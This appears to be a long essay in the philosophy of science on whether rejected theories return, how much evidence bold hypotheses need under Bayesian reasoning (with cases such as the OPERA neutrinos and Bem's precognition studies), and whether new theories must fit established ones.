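In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later rejected. Many philosophers have argued from such cases that scientists will probably reject today's successful theories too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls this the pessimistic induction. The return of a rejected theory can also support this argument, because scientists usually have to give up an accepted theory to bring it back. Geologists, for example, could not accept that continents move without giving up the view that they are fixed.

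Laudan chose his examples to make a point, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of successful theories fail. Ludwig Fahrbach, whose figures Mizrahi cites, adds that scientists abandoned every theory on the list more than a century ago. Science has grown so fast that this was during the first 5% of all scientific work. This is a good reason not to assume that theories still fail at the old rate, but it does not show that the new rate is low, since recent theories have had less time to fail.

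Another difficulty with the projection is what *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* calls attrition. Suppose that scientists have accepted a hundred theories, eighty of them false, and have since discarded sixty of the false ones. Forty theories remain, of which twenty are false. The failure rate is 80% for all the theories ever accepted, but 50% for those that remain. Testing can thus make the current stock of theories more reliable than the historical record suggests, although in this example it is still not very reliable.

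Kyle Stanford made a different argument in 2006: scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they had and that their successors accepted, so we should expect our own theories to have good alternatives that nobody has thought of. The four returns support Stanford's argument better than Laudan's. Neither Stas nor Prout's defenders considered atoms that differ in weight but not in chemistry until Crookes suggested something of the kind. Most geologists in the 1920s were choosing between two wrong ideas, that the continents are fixed and that they plough through the ocean floor.

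Even so, Stanford's argument applies better to some claims than to others. Geologists may one day have a better theory of what drives the plates, but it is very hard to imagine one in which Africa and South America were never joined. Peter Vickers (2018), in *The misleading evidence that fooled scientists for decades*, argues that badly misleading evidence is rare. One of his examples of such evidence involves Johann Friedrich Meckel, who believed that humans develop through the stages of less perfect animals and so predicted in 1811 that human embryos would have gill slits. Anatomists found slits in the necks of embryos in 1827, but the best explanation for them is that humans and fish have a common ancestor.

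Another example is Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the colours of light that hydrogen absorbs and emits. He derived it from a false model in which electrons orbit the nucleus like tiny balls. In 1928 Paul Dirac derived the same formula from quantum mechanics. Vickers thinks that radically false theories usually make radically false predictions, and that successes like Sommerfeld's are therefore exceptional. He may well be right, but he supports this with examples, much as Laudan did, rather than by counting cases.

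In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers argues that some scientific claims are settled for good. He thinks we can recognise them when at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state the claim without hedging, as long as their community is large, international and diverse. The rejection of continental drift does not look like a counterexample, because the theory kept some able supporters in several countries. The ulcer case doesn't either, because doctors in 1950 disagreed about what causes ulcers. The belief that a healthy stomach contains no bacteria is a harder case for his view. Researchers kept reporting bacteria in stomachs and explaining them away as accidental. If nearly all specialists held that belief, then agreement is a good sign that a claim is settled only when many of those who agree have checked it themselves with methods that could have proved them wrong.

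### Tenacity, pluralism and keeping records

In 1970 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend drew on cases like these to defend a "principle of tenacity", the principle that scientists should choose a promising theory and stick to it even when it runs into considerable difficulties. He argued that people can improve a theory and that the observations against it may be mistaken. He often pointed out that Copernicus had revived an ancient idea that nearly everyone thought absurd.

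Tenacity helped continental drift. Alexander du Toit kept collecting evidence for it in South Africa, and around 1930 Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in hot rock beneath the crust could move the continents, which is close to the modern view. If a few doctors had persisted and used a silver stain, they might have found the ulcer bacterium decades earlier. But persisting with Prout's hypothesis would not have led nineteenth-century chemists to isotopes, because they had no means of separating them. Nor could defending Newton's claim that light speeds up in water have led anyone to the photon.

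Some of the decisive evidence for continental drift came from people who didn't believe in it. Lamont Geological Laboratory in New York collected huge amounts of data about the ocean floor under its director Maurice Ewing, who firmly opposed drift. Le Pichon was at Lamont when he saw the magnetic data that changed his mind.

Like Lakatos's method, Feyerabend's principle includes no rule for when to stop working on a theory. Nobody can work on every rejected theory that once looked promising, and a scientist who gives one up may simply have better work to do.

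Hasok Chang argues that scientists should maintain several systems of science at once. In *Is Water H2O?* (2012) he defends phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things give off. They held that all metals are rich in phlogiston, which explained why metals share so many properties. Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory, which treated metals as elements, did not explain this. Chang thinks that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon, and that if some had kept it they might have come sooner to ideas about electrons and chemical energy. They would not have had to believe that the old theory was completely true. He argues that nobody knows in advance which system will prove useful, and that people working in different systems can correct and borrow from each other.

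Radomski and colleagues think the ulcer case illustrates the danger Chang has in mind, losing a fruitful line of research. The phlogiston case supports Chang less well, because nobody can check what chemists would have discovered if they had kept the theory, and scientists found electrons without it. Maintaining a system of science also takes considerable resources, because it needs people who know how to use it. Chang's argument works best when a rival explains something that the accepted theory does not and further work on the rival would take fairly few resources.

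Because rejected theories sometimes return, it is worth keeping good records of them and letting some people work on them, but this is not a reason to believe any particular one. In 1954, most doctors could reasonably think that bacteria probably did not cause ulcers. But Freedberg and Barron's paper was available, and pathologists already used silver stains routinely to look for syphilis. Someone who thought the bacterial hypothesis had one chance in ten of being true could still have tried such a stain on a few samples of stomach lining.

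## How much evidence does a bold hypothesis need?

Suppose a doctor in 1954 thought the bacterial theory of ulcers had a one-in-ten chance of being true, then tried a silver stain and saw bacteria. Popper would have told him that the theory had passed a test, but that this was no reason to think it more probable. An older tradition holds that people should believe a hypothesis only as far as the evidence supports it, so a surprising hypothesis needs more evidence than an ordinary one.

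### Miracles and lotteries

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He thought a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other should leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one should make us fairly sure. He applied this to witnesses, whom we trust because we have usually found them right. If a witness reports an event unlike anything we have seen, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of nature. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event itself.

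Bayes' rule tells us exactly how much evidence is needed. Suppose the odds on an event are 1 to a million, and a witness is a thousand times more likely to report it if it happened than if it did not. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the initial odds by it gives odds of 1 to 1,000 after her report, so she is still almost certainly wrong. For the event to be more probable than not, the Bayes factor has to be larger than the initial odds against it.

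Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes' work, objected that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events, such as a newspaper's report of a lottery result. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong number one time in a hundred. The odds against any particular ticket are about a million to one, yet we are right to believe the newspaper, because a misprint could have produced any of the other numbers. The probability of printing this number by mistake is only about one in a hundred million, so the Bayes factor is about 99 million and the odds that this ticket won rise to 99 to 1 in favor. An improbable event therefore needs no unusual evidence if a false report of it would have been even more improbable.

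The mathematician W. K. Clifford turned Hume's principle into a moral rule in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought the man was equally guilty whether the ship sank or arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. A century later the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) applies it to particle physics, but neither the saying nor Clifford's rule specifies how much evidence is enough.

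### Starting from 1 to 100

Suppose the odds that a bold hypothesis is true are 1 to 100. Researchers test it in a study that has an 80% chance of a significant result if the hypothesis is true (its power) and a 5% chance if it is false. A significant result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16 (the Bayes factor), which raises them to 16 to 100, a probability of about 0.14. Reaching a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, would take a Bayes factor of 1,900.

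Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, uses this arithmetic to argue that many unreliable findings in science come from how journals select results, not only from careless or dishonest researchers. If readers learn only that a result was significant at the 5% level, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however many people took part. Our hypothesis could reach a probability of at most 0.17. A significant result from a study with 80% power can make a hypothesis 95% probable only if its probability was already at least 0.54.

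Researchers can get past this limit by using a stricter threshold. At the 0.5% level, the hypothesis needs a starting probability of only about 0.11. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease use a threshold of 5 in 100 million, so they can start from a probability of about one in 840,000. Researchers can also repeat the study. Two independent significant results multiply the odds by 256 and raise the probability of our hypothesis to 0.72, and a third raises it to 0.98.

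Pollanen's limit applies only to readers who are told only whether a result is significant. Suppose the hypothesis predicts a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which gives a study 80% power. An observed difference of 2 standard errors is significant, but its Bayes factor is only about 5. The Bayes factor is about 50 for a difference of 2.8 standard errors and about 1,450 for a difference of 4. The last of these would raise the probability of our hypothesis to 0.94 in a single study. Reporting the actual difference can therefore raise the probability of a bold hypothesis as much as repeating the study.

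Undisclosed searching weakens the evidence from a significant result. If it raises the real false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, the result multiplies the odds by only 4 and raises the hypothesis's probability to only 0.04.

### What a precise prediction can earn

A more specific hypothesis is less probable at first, but a correct prediction supports it more strongly. Suppose an experiment has 100 possible outcomes. A bold hypothesis implies one of them, and its rival makes all 100 equally probable. If the predicted outcome occurs, the Bayes factor is 100, so prior odds of 1 to 100 on the bold hypothesis become even. Any other outcome refutes it.

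Precision is not enough by itself. Suppose a hundred people each predict a different one of a hundred possible outcomes, so that one of them must be right. If each hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 100 against the rival, the odds on the whole group are even. After the experiment, the winner has even odds and the others are ruled out, so the odds on the group are unchanged. A correct prediction supports the idea behind a hypothesis only if that idea could not just as easily have led to a prediction of one of the other outcomes.

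Einstein's theory of gravitation met this condition for Mercury, because it allowed only one figure for the planet's extra motion. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, calculated how strongly this success supported the theory. They took their data from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. In 1921 Poor put the unexplained motion at 41.6 seconds of arc per century, with an error that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2, and gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9.

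The rival was Newton's theory with an adjustable quantity added, such as a small change to the exponent in the law of gravity. By choosing the quantity, an astronomer could get almost any figure for Mercury, forwards or backwards. Very large figures were ruled out because they would have shown up in the orbits of other planets. Jefferys and Berger therefore represented the rival's predictions by a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50. The height of each theory's curve at 41.6 shows how strongly the theory predicted that figure. It is 0.16 for Einstein's theory and 0.0056 for the adjustable one, so the Bayes factor is 28.6.

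An astronomer who began by giving Einstein's theory a probability of 0.5 should now give it 0.97, and one who began at 0.1 should now give it 0.76. An astronomer who began with odds of 1 to 100 in its favor should now give it only 0.22, which means still thinking the theory probably false and waiting for further evidence.

The standard deviation of 50 looks arbitrary, but when Jefferys and Berger tried others, the Bayes factor never fell below 27.76. The factor is at least 15 for any curve that is symmetrical and falls away on both sides of zero, even if it is not bell-shaped. Symmetry matters because a rival that allowed only forward motion would predict 41.6 twice as well, which would cut the original factor to about 14. More accurate measurements matter more, because they let a successful precise prediction give a theory more support. Costa's factor for the same planet is about 400, largely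 because Costa used an error of 0.5 instead of 2.

*The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), a post on Mayo's blog, discusses a problem with such calculations. If probability measures a person's uncertainty, then in 1915 Mercury's motion already had a probability of 1 whichever theory was true, because astronomers had known about it for decades. It therefore could not favour either theory. Jefferys and Berger avoid the problem by asking what each theory would have led people to expect before they saw the data. This is the right question, but astronomers can answer it only by imagining that they did not know about the motion.

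### Five standard deviations

Particle physicists do not normally announce a discovery until the signal is five standard deviations above what they would expect without a new particle. *Higgs in a box* (2022) puts the chance of random fluctuations alone producing such a signal at 1 in 3.5 million, and warns that this is not the probability that the new particle does not exist. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), the rule goes back to the 1960s, when physicists were looking for new particles as bumps in graphs. They looked at so many graphs that some large bumps were bound to appear by chance.

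Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, thinks a single rule for every search is "far too blunt a tool". He suggests different thresholds for different searches, depending partly on how surprising the discovery would be, how many places a chance fluctuation could have appeared in, and systematic errors, which do not average out as data accumulate.

| Search | Surprising? | Places for a chance signal | Systematic errors | Standard deviations |
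|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | One | No | 3 |
| Higgs boson | Moderately | Many possible masses | Moderate | 5 |
| Supersymmetric partners of known particles | Yes | Very many | Yes | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | No | Enormously many | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously | One | Yes | More than 8 |

The accepted theory of particles implied that top quarks should sometimes appear singly, so not finding them would have been more surprising than finding them. Gravitational waves were expected too, but they could arrive at any time and in many forms. Raising the threshold from five standard deviations to eight takes about two and a half times as much data, because the number of standard deviations normally grows with the square root of the amount of data.

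Lyons also shows that physicists cannot simply convert standard deviations into support for a hypothesis, because a result that is very improbable on one hypothesis can still support it if the result is even more improbable on the rival. Suppose that an experiment should record 1 event on average if there is no new particle and 10 if there is one. It records 10, which is about five standard deviations above the number expected without the particle and favours the particle by more than a million to one. The physicists then take ten times as much data, so the expected numbers are 10 and 100, and they record 31 events. That is again about five standard deviations above the number expected without the particle, but it is so far below 100 that it favours "no particle" by about 120 million to one.

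### Neutrinos and a loose cable

In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, had apparently travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had gone 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust, from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to Gran Sasso in Italy, and arrived about 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had timed more than 15,000 of them, and the result was six standard deviations from the speed of light. The chance of a random fluctuation that large is about one in a billion.

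When OPERA's neutrinos seemed to exceed the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million, hardly any physicists concluded that Einstein was wrong. His theory had passed a century of tests, and neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that the team had found no explanation after months of checks and asked other physicists to examine the measurement.

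The team repeated the experiment that autumn with much shorter pulses and got the same result from about 20 neutrinos. They then found that an optical cable to the detector's main clock was badly connected, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues explained in the revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011). This delayed the time signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had partly hidden the error. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the margin of error. Another experiment at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, had its own clock and had already found seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

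The odds of a billion to one did not include the chance of a fault like this one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was one chance in a thousand of an unnoticed fault that would make neutrinos seem early by about this much. The result then had a probability of at least one in a thousand even if nothing travels faster than light, so its Bayes factor could not exceed 1,000. A physicist who began with odds of 1 to a million that neutrinos could travel faster than light should have ended with odds no better than 1 to 1,000.

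Even Lyons's threshold of eight standard deviations would not have been enough to prevent the mistake. The team had estimated its systematic errors at 7.4 nanoseconds. Unlimited data would have removed every other error, leaving the result at 60.7/7.4, or 8.2 standard deviations, with the cable still loose. Timing seven neutrinos with a different clock gave better evidence than timing any number with the original one.

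### Bem's experiments

The psychologist Daryl Bem set off a similar dispute in the same year, when he reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants that he took as evidence that people can sense the future (Bem, 2011). He reversed the order of steps in familiar experiments. In one, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the picture's position only afterwards. In another, they tried to recall a list of words and then practised some of them, so that Bem could test whether the later practice had improved their recall. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

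Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, recalculated the results as Bayes factors. One of the ten tests gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave only weak evidence either way. Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied that the same data strongly supported precognition under a more reasonable prior.

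They disagreed about what precognition predicts, which is a different question from how probable it is. Calculating a Bayes factor requires an assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed. *Wagenmakers' Default Prior is Inconsistent with the Observed Results in Psychologial Research* (2016) points out that Wagenmakers gave a probability of one half to effects larger than one standard deviation, though most effects in psychology are much smaller.

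A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of nine experiments has 100 participants and finds an effect of exactly 0.22. If we represent the effects we expect by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each experiment has a Bayes factor of about 1.1, and multiplying all nine gives about 2. If we use a standard deviation of 0.25, each has a factor of about 3, and multiplying all nine gives about 19,000. Bem and his colleagues were right that effects in psychology are usually small, and that a test designed to find large effects understates the evidence for small ones.

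But a factor of 19,000 assumes that nothing else could have produced the results. Ritchie (2012) notes that Bem's effects were larger in the experiments with fewer participants, which may mean that Bem stopped collecting data when the results looked good. As with the neutrinos, the chance of such a problem limits the Bayes factor, and the best remedy was for others to repeat the experiments. Ritchie reported three preregistered repeats of the word-practice experiment, which had shown Bem's largest effect, and none reproduced it. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, part of an online record of replications, lists eight attempts to repeat Bem's work, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. Bem and other researchers later pooled a larger set of experiments and still found an effect of about the original size, but pooling experiments can't remove their faults.

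A panel that included believers and sceptics then designed a much larger repeat of the curtain experiment, described in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*. The laboratories published their data as they collected them, and outside auditors checked the procedures. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, compared with 53.07% in Bem's experiment and the 50% expected by chance.

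Most psychologists had never believed Bem, but many stopped trusting their own methods. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* quotes the observation that Bem had used the same procedures as many social psychologists. Their distrust was reasonable. If standard methods strongly support a claim that is almost certainly false, one should doubt the methods and the other results that depend on them.

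### Do surprising findings replicate less often?

If surprising hypotheses start with lower odds of being true, they should more often turn out to be false even after a significant result. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, tested this in 2015. They repeated 100 studies published in three leading journals in 2008, and 36% of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction. They also rated how surprising each original finding was, and more surprising findings replicated less often. The correlation was modest, at about −0.24, so surprise alone would be a poor guide to which findings to trust.

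People without special knowledge can also pick out some of the doubtful findings. In 2020 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 social science studies. The participants correctly predicted whether a study had replicated 59% of the time, or 67% when the descriptions also stated how strong the original evidence was. So a hypothesis's plausibility and the strength of the evidence each helped people predict whether it would hold up.

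Pollanen thinks that low starting odds could account for much of the 36% figure. If 10% of the hypotheses psychologists tested were true and their studies had 35% power, a significant result multiplied the odds that a hypothesis was true by 7, and about 44% of significant findings were true. From this he gets a replication rate of 36%. That rate holds if the repeat studies would detect about three quarters of true effects, but it rises to 43% if they would detect 92%, as the collaboration itself estimated.

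The figure of 10% is also an assumption. If 25% of the hypotheses were true but undisclosed searching had raised the false-positive rate to 15%, the proportion of true findings would again be 44%. We therefore can't tell from the overall replication rate whether psychologists tested too many improbable hypotheses or tested plausible ones badly. The finding about surprise suggests that improbable hypotheses were at least part of the problem.

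### Whose odds, and how low?

Critics of this approach ask whose starting odds scientists should use. The choice matters less when the evidence is strong and independent, because someone who starts at 1 to 10 and someone who starts at 1 to 1,000 will both be nearly certain after a Bayes factor of a million. When the evidence is weaker, scientists can publish the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own odds, although the dispute over Bem shows that the factor can also depend on a debatable choice. It is a separate question whether a hypothesis should start with low odds because it conflicts with accepted theory.

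People who start with low odds may reject a true report at first, but enough independent evidence should change their minds. Hume said that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. Suppose that the prince gives frost odds of 1 to 10,000, and that a traveller is 50 times more likely to describe it if it exists than if it doesn't. After one traveller's report, the prince should still doubt it. After three independent reports, his odds should be 12.5 to 1 in favour. If all three travellers heard the story from the same sailor, their reports count as one, and he should still doubt it.

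The prince can change his mind because his initial probability was not too low. To illustrate their argument, Wagenmakers and colleagues gave precognition a probability of 10^−20. In principle, the testimony of twelve independent travellers would overcome even that, but in practice there is always some chance of a shared mistake. If that chance is as high as one in a thousand, no amount of testimony can multiply the odds by more than about a thousand, so testimony could never persuade someone who starts at 10^−20. Physicists have been wrong about fundamental matters often enough that nobody should be so sure.

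William James complained in 1896 that Clifford cared too much about avoiding error, since people who refuse to believe anything without ample evidence also miss truths. Scientists can avoid much of this loss by working on hypotheses they do not yet believe. The OPERA team, for example, spent months on a result they would not interpret. The main danger is that people who think a hypothesis is unlikely will also refuse to test it or to fund others to test it.

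### Refusing to use probabilities

Popper rejected this approach because he held that scientists want hypotheses that are highly informative and therefore improbable. He could say that the physicists treated the neutrino result as he advised when they demanded an independent test before accepting that it refuted Einstein. But starting odds explain why physicists asked for so much more evidence about neutrinos than about single top quarks, and Popper's advice does not, because he wanted every refutation tested. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a robot called Adam that chose experiments to decide between hypotheses about yeast and then revised the probability of each, which Popper thought scientists should not do.

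Mayo objects to judging a hypothesis by the group it comes from. She imagines a student, Isaac, who does very well on tests of college readiness. Students who are ready nearly always do this well, and only 5% of the others do. But Isaac comes from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready, so by Bayes' rule the probability that he is ready is only about 0.02. Mayo thinks it absurd to count such good results as poor evidence just because of where he lives.

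She is right that the tests were good and that Isaac's town does not make them worse. His results multiply the odds that he is ready by 20, wherever he comes from. Still, if a college knew nothing else and admitted every student from the town with results like his, about 98% of them would not be ready. The college needs the low starting odds to decide what to believe, but it should also look at Isaac's schoolwork if it can. Similarly, the proportion of true hypotheses in a field is a reasonable starting point only for someone who knows nothing more about the hypothesis being tested.

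## Must a new hypothesis fit established theory?

Physicists gave faster-than-light neutrinos very low odds mainly because they would contradict relativity. Many philosophers think scientists should treat every new hypothesis this way, asking for more evidence the more it contradicts accepted theory. Paul Feyerabend thought a strict policy of this kind does harm because it protects whichever theory came first.

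### A card trick and a crossword

Quine and J. S. Ullian make the case for fit in *The Web of Belief* (1978). They list five virtues of a hypothesis: conservatism, modesty, simplicity, generality and refutability. A hypothesis is conservative if people can accept it without giving up many of their earlier beliefs. In their example, a friend who does magic tricks names the card you have just drawn. He may have been lucky, but he probably wouldn't have attempted a trick that works one time in fifty-two. He may have marked the cards, but they are yours. Sleight of hand conflicts only with your belief that you would have noticed it, whereas telepathy conflicts with much of what you believe about the world. Conservatism therefore favours sleight of hand.

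Quine and Ullian prefer hypotheses that conflict with few earlier beliefs, because those beliefs usually have evidence behind them. Anyone who denies that energy is conserved, for example, has to explain why engines, batteries and chemical reactions have all behaved as if it were. They also compare a new hypothesis to a leap in the dark, in which a small error of direction takes you further off target the longer the leap is. They admit that the truth may be very far from what we now believe, but they would rather approach it in many short steps. Another virtue can still outweigh conservatism, as simplicity did when Einstein gave up the ether and old ideas of space and time.

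Quine and Ullian's account of refutability connects fit with risk. They consider a hypothesis more refutable the more of their existing beliefs people would have to give up to save it. If a hypothesis depends on well-supported beliefs and its predictions fail, saving it means giving up some of those beliefs. An astrologer can always say that he overlooked a planet's position, without giving up any established belief.

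In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), the philosopher Susan Haack compares evidence to a crossword. The clues stand for experience, and the completed entries stand for other beliefs. A solver should be more confident of an entry if it fits both its clue and the entries that cross it, especially if those entries are secure and much of the puzzle is complete. For example, Mercury, Jupiter and Neptune all fit the clue "planet" with seven letters, but a crossing entry that puts a P in the third square rules out Mercury.

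Haack adds that the crossing entries must be secure independently of the one in question. If the solver chose the crossing word only because it fit with Neptune, the P gives her no reason to prefer Neptune to Mercury. Haack's comparison also allows bold changes. A solver who erases a whole corner has improved her solution if she then finds words that fit all the clues there, including some she could not solve before.

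### What a successor has to keep

In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post proposed that a new theory should turn into the old one under the conditions in which tests have confirmed the old one well, and so explain why the old one succeeded. Quine and Ullian write that such a theory "inherits the evidence of the old theory rather than having to overcome it". Relativity is an example. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's speed in its orbit, Einstein's formula for momentum gives a figure only 5 parts in a billion higher than Newton's. Nearly all the earlier evidence for Newton's mechanics therefore fits Einstein's too.

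Popper came close to this view in the last section of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he wrote that only a more universal and more testable theory can supersede a well-corroborated one, and that it must contain the old theory "or at least a good approximation to it". He did not think this made science inductive. People propose conjectures of every degree of universality, but those too far from the testable science of their day yield no new predictions that anyone can check, as was long the case with atomism. The conjectures that are connected to current science are usually attempts to solve one of its difficulties. So a theory can be as bold as Popper wanted and still have to reproduce what its predecessor got right.

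A new theory does not always explain everything the old one did. When chemists gave up phlogiston, they also gave up its explanation of why metals are so alike. Post's rule is more convincing for measurements the old theory predicted correctly than for every explanation it offered.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks many of his colleagues have forgotten how much of established theory successful new theories keep. In *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics* (2018), he suggests that theoretical physics has been relatively sterile for decades partly because physicists took their philosophy uncritically from Popper and from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who emphasised how sharply scientific revolutions break with the past. He told Scientific American in *The Philosophy of Guessing Has Harmed Physics, Expert Says* that the result is a physics of "why not?", in which people propose ideas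 such as another dimension because nothing forbids them.

Rovelli's examples of progress begin with conflicts between theories that already worked. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he says that Newton started from a mismatch between Galileo's laws and Kepler's. Einstein started from one between Maxwell's equations and the relativity of velocity, and later from one between Newton's gravity and special relativity. Rovelli also complains that physicists now use falsifiability to evaluate theories, when Popper meant it only to distinguish science from non-science.

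Rovelli is not quite right about Popper, who did rank theories by how much they rule out. But his complaint does apply to physicists who remember that ranking and forget that a successor must contain the old theory. His evidence that forgetting this requirement has held physics back is mixed. He cites the discoveries of gravitational waves and the Higgs boson, both of which confirmed theories that were decades old, and the failure to find supersymmetric particles at CERN. But supersymmetry adds particles to the accepted theory without discarding relativity or quantum mechanics, so its failure does not show that physicists discarded too much. Progress may also have slowed because the accepted theories agree with nearly every measurement physicists can make, which leaves few discrepancies to work from.

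### Feyerabend's attack on consistency

Feyerabend argues for the opposite policy in chapter 3 of *Against Method*, first published in 1975. He attacks what he calls the consistency condition, the demand that new hypotheses agree with accepted theories. Newton's theory would have failed this condition because it contradicts Galileo's law, which gives a falling body a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration increases slightly as the body approaches the Earth, by about 3 parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres. Galileo could not have detected so small an increase.

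Suppose that an accepted theory agrees with every observation so far, to within the margin of error, and that a new theory differs from it only within that margin or in cases nobody has observed. The same observations then support both theories. Rejecting the new theory because it contradicts the accepted one treats the untested part of the accepted theory as if it were evidence. If the new theory had come first, the requirement to fit established theory would have favoured it instead. Feyerabend concludes that this requirement preserves the older theory rather than the better one.

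This is a good argument against a strict rule, but it does not make the two theories equally credible. The law that all swans are white except on an unvisited lake also agrees with every observation so far, but nobody should take it as seriously as the simpler law. If people can learn from experience at all, they can learn something about unobserved cases from similar ones they have observed. Feyerabend does show that a theory deserves no credit just for being older.

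Feyerabend then considers a possible defense of the condition. Adopting a rival that fits the same facts would require physicists to learn new mathematics and rewrite their textbooks, and the new theory would be no better supported than the old one. On this view, only new facts can show where a theory goes wrong, so scientists should spend their time looking for them. Feyerabend answers that this assumes scientists can find the relevant facts without a rival theory. In a 1962 paper, he had already asked for some guarantee that people who accept an all-embracing theory can still identify facts that contradict it.

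### The grains that never stop moving

His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in water that the botanist Robert Brown described in 1828. The second law of thermodynamics, as nineteenth-century physicists understood it, rules out a machine that draws heat from surroundings at a single temperature and keeps turning it into motion. A jiggling grain seems to be such a machine, because the water's resistance slows it down and heat from the water sets it moving again.

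To show directly that a grain breaks the law, physicists would have had to measure the heat the water lost and trace the grain's exact path, to find how much energy it gained and how much it spent pushing through the water. Feyerabend argues that both measurements were impossible, and the quantities involved support his claim. At room temperature, a grain's energy of motion averages about 6 × 10^−21 joules. Warming a cubic millimetre of water by a millionth of a degree takes nearly 700 billion times as much energy.

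Physicists got round the difficulty by using a rival theory, in which heat is the random motion of molecules. In 1905 Einstein used it to calculate how far the molecules should push a grain. On average, the square of its displacement in any one direction is

kTt / (3πηr),

where T is the temperature, t the time, η the water's viscosity (its resistance to flow), r the grain's radius and k a constant that relates temperature to the energy of molecules. By Einstein's calculation, a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically move about six times its own width in a minute, and twice as far in four minutes. An observer with a microscope needs to record only where the grain starts and where it ends up, and can ignore both its path and the heat. Jean Perrin confirmed the predictions between 1908 and 1911.

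Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, defend Feyerabend's use of this case. They stress that people had watched the grains for decades before Einstein's theory explained what the movements meant. Einstein also accepted that the molecular theory, which he supported, could fail the test, writing that a failed prediction would provide "a weighty argument" against it. After Perrin's experiments, even Wilhelm Ostwald, a prominent opponent of atomic theory, accepted that atoms exist. Modern textbooks often restrict the classical laws to systems so large that random fluctuations hardly matter.

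The philosopher Ronald Laymon objected in 1977 that physicists could have refuted the second law without the molecular theory. From 1888 the French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy tested possible outside causes of Brownian motion and ruled them out. If nothing outside the liquid was driving the grains, their motion contradicted the law, and Gouy drew that conclusion seventeen years before Einstein's paper. Couvalis replied in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) that the law was not refuted until a rival theory's remarkable predictions had come true, because before then an unknown source of energy might have been moving the grains. This worry was reasonable, since X-rays, for example, were not discovered until 1895.

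Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy was a fervent believer in atoms, and that his experiments persuaded only people who already shared his view. The most widely accepted explanation was still Sigmund Exner's, that small currents in the liquid carried the grains. In 1904 Henri Poincaré discussed Gouy's results and thought the classical principles might yet emerge "victorious and intact".

Gouy's belief in atoms may explain why he did the experiments, but someone with no opinion about atoms could have ruled out the same causes. A critic can also suggest an unknown source of energy after any experiment, so if that were enough to prevent a refutation, it would prevent one even when there was a rival theory. Feyerabend was therefore wrong to say that a refutation was impossible without a rival. The history does support the weaker claim that a rival theory can make the evidence against an established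 one more convincing. Gouy's experiments gave physicists a reason to doubt the second law, but Einstein's formula for the size of the movements persuaded people whom Gouy had not. Mercury's orbit also counted for much more against Newton's theory once a rival theory implied the right figure.

Larry Laudan criticised Feyerabend's use of history more generally. Salimena (2022), in *O diálogo entre Feyerabend e Laudan e sua repercussão para um modelo*, explains that Laudan regarded a rule of method as advice about the best means to an end. On this view, a few famous scientists who succeeded by breaking a rule do not show that it is bad advice. A critic would have to show that the rule regularly fails or that another works better. Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and thought that scientists could reasonably pursue a theory that was solving problems quickly even if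 they did not yet accept it. Feyerabend replied that this gets the order wrong, since a theory cannot solve problems until somebody has worked on it.

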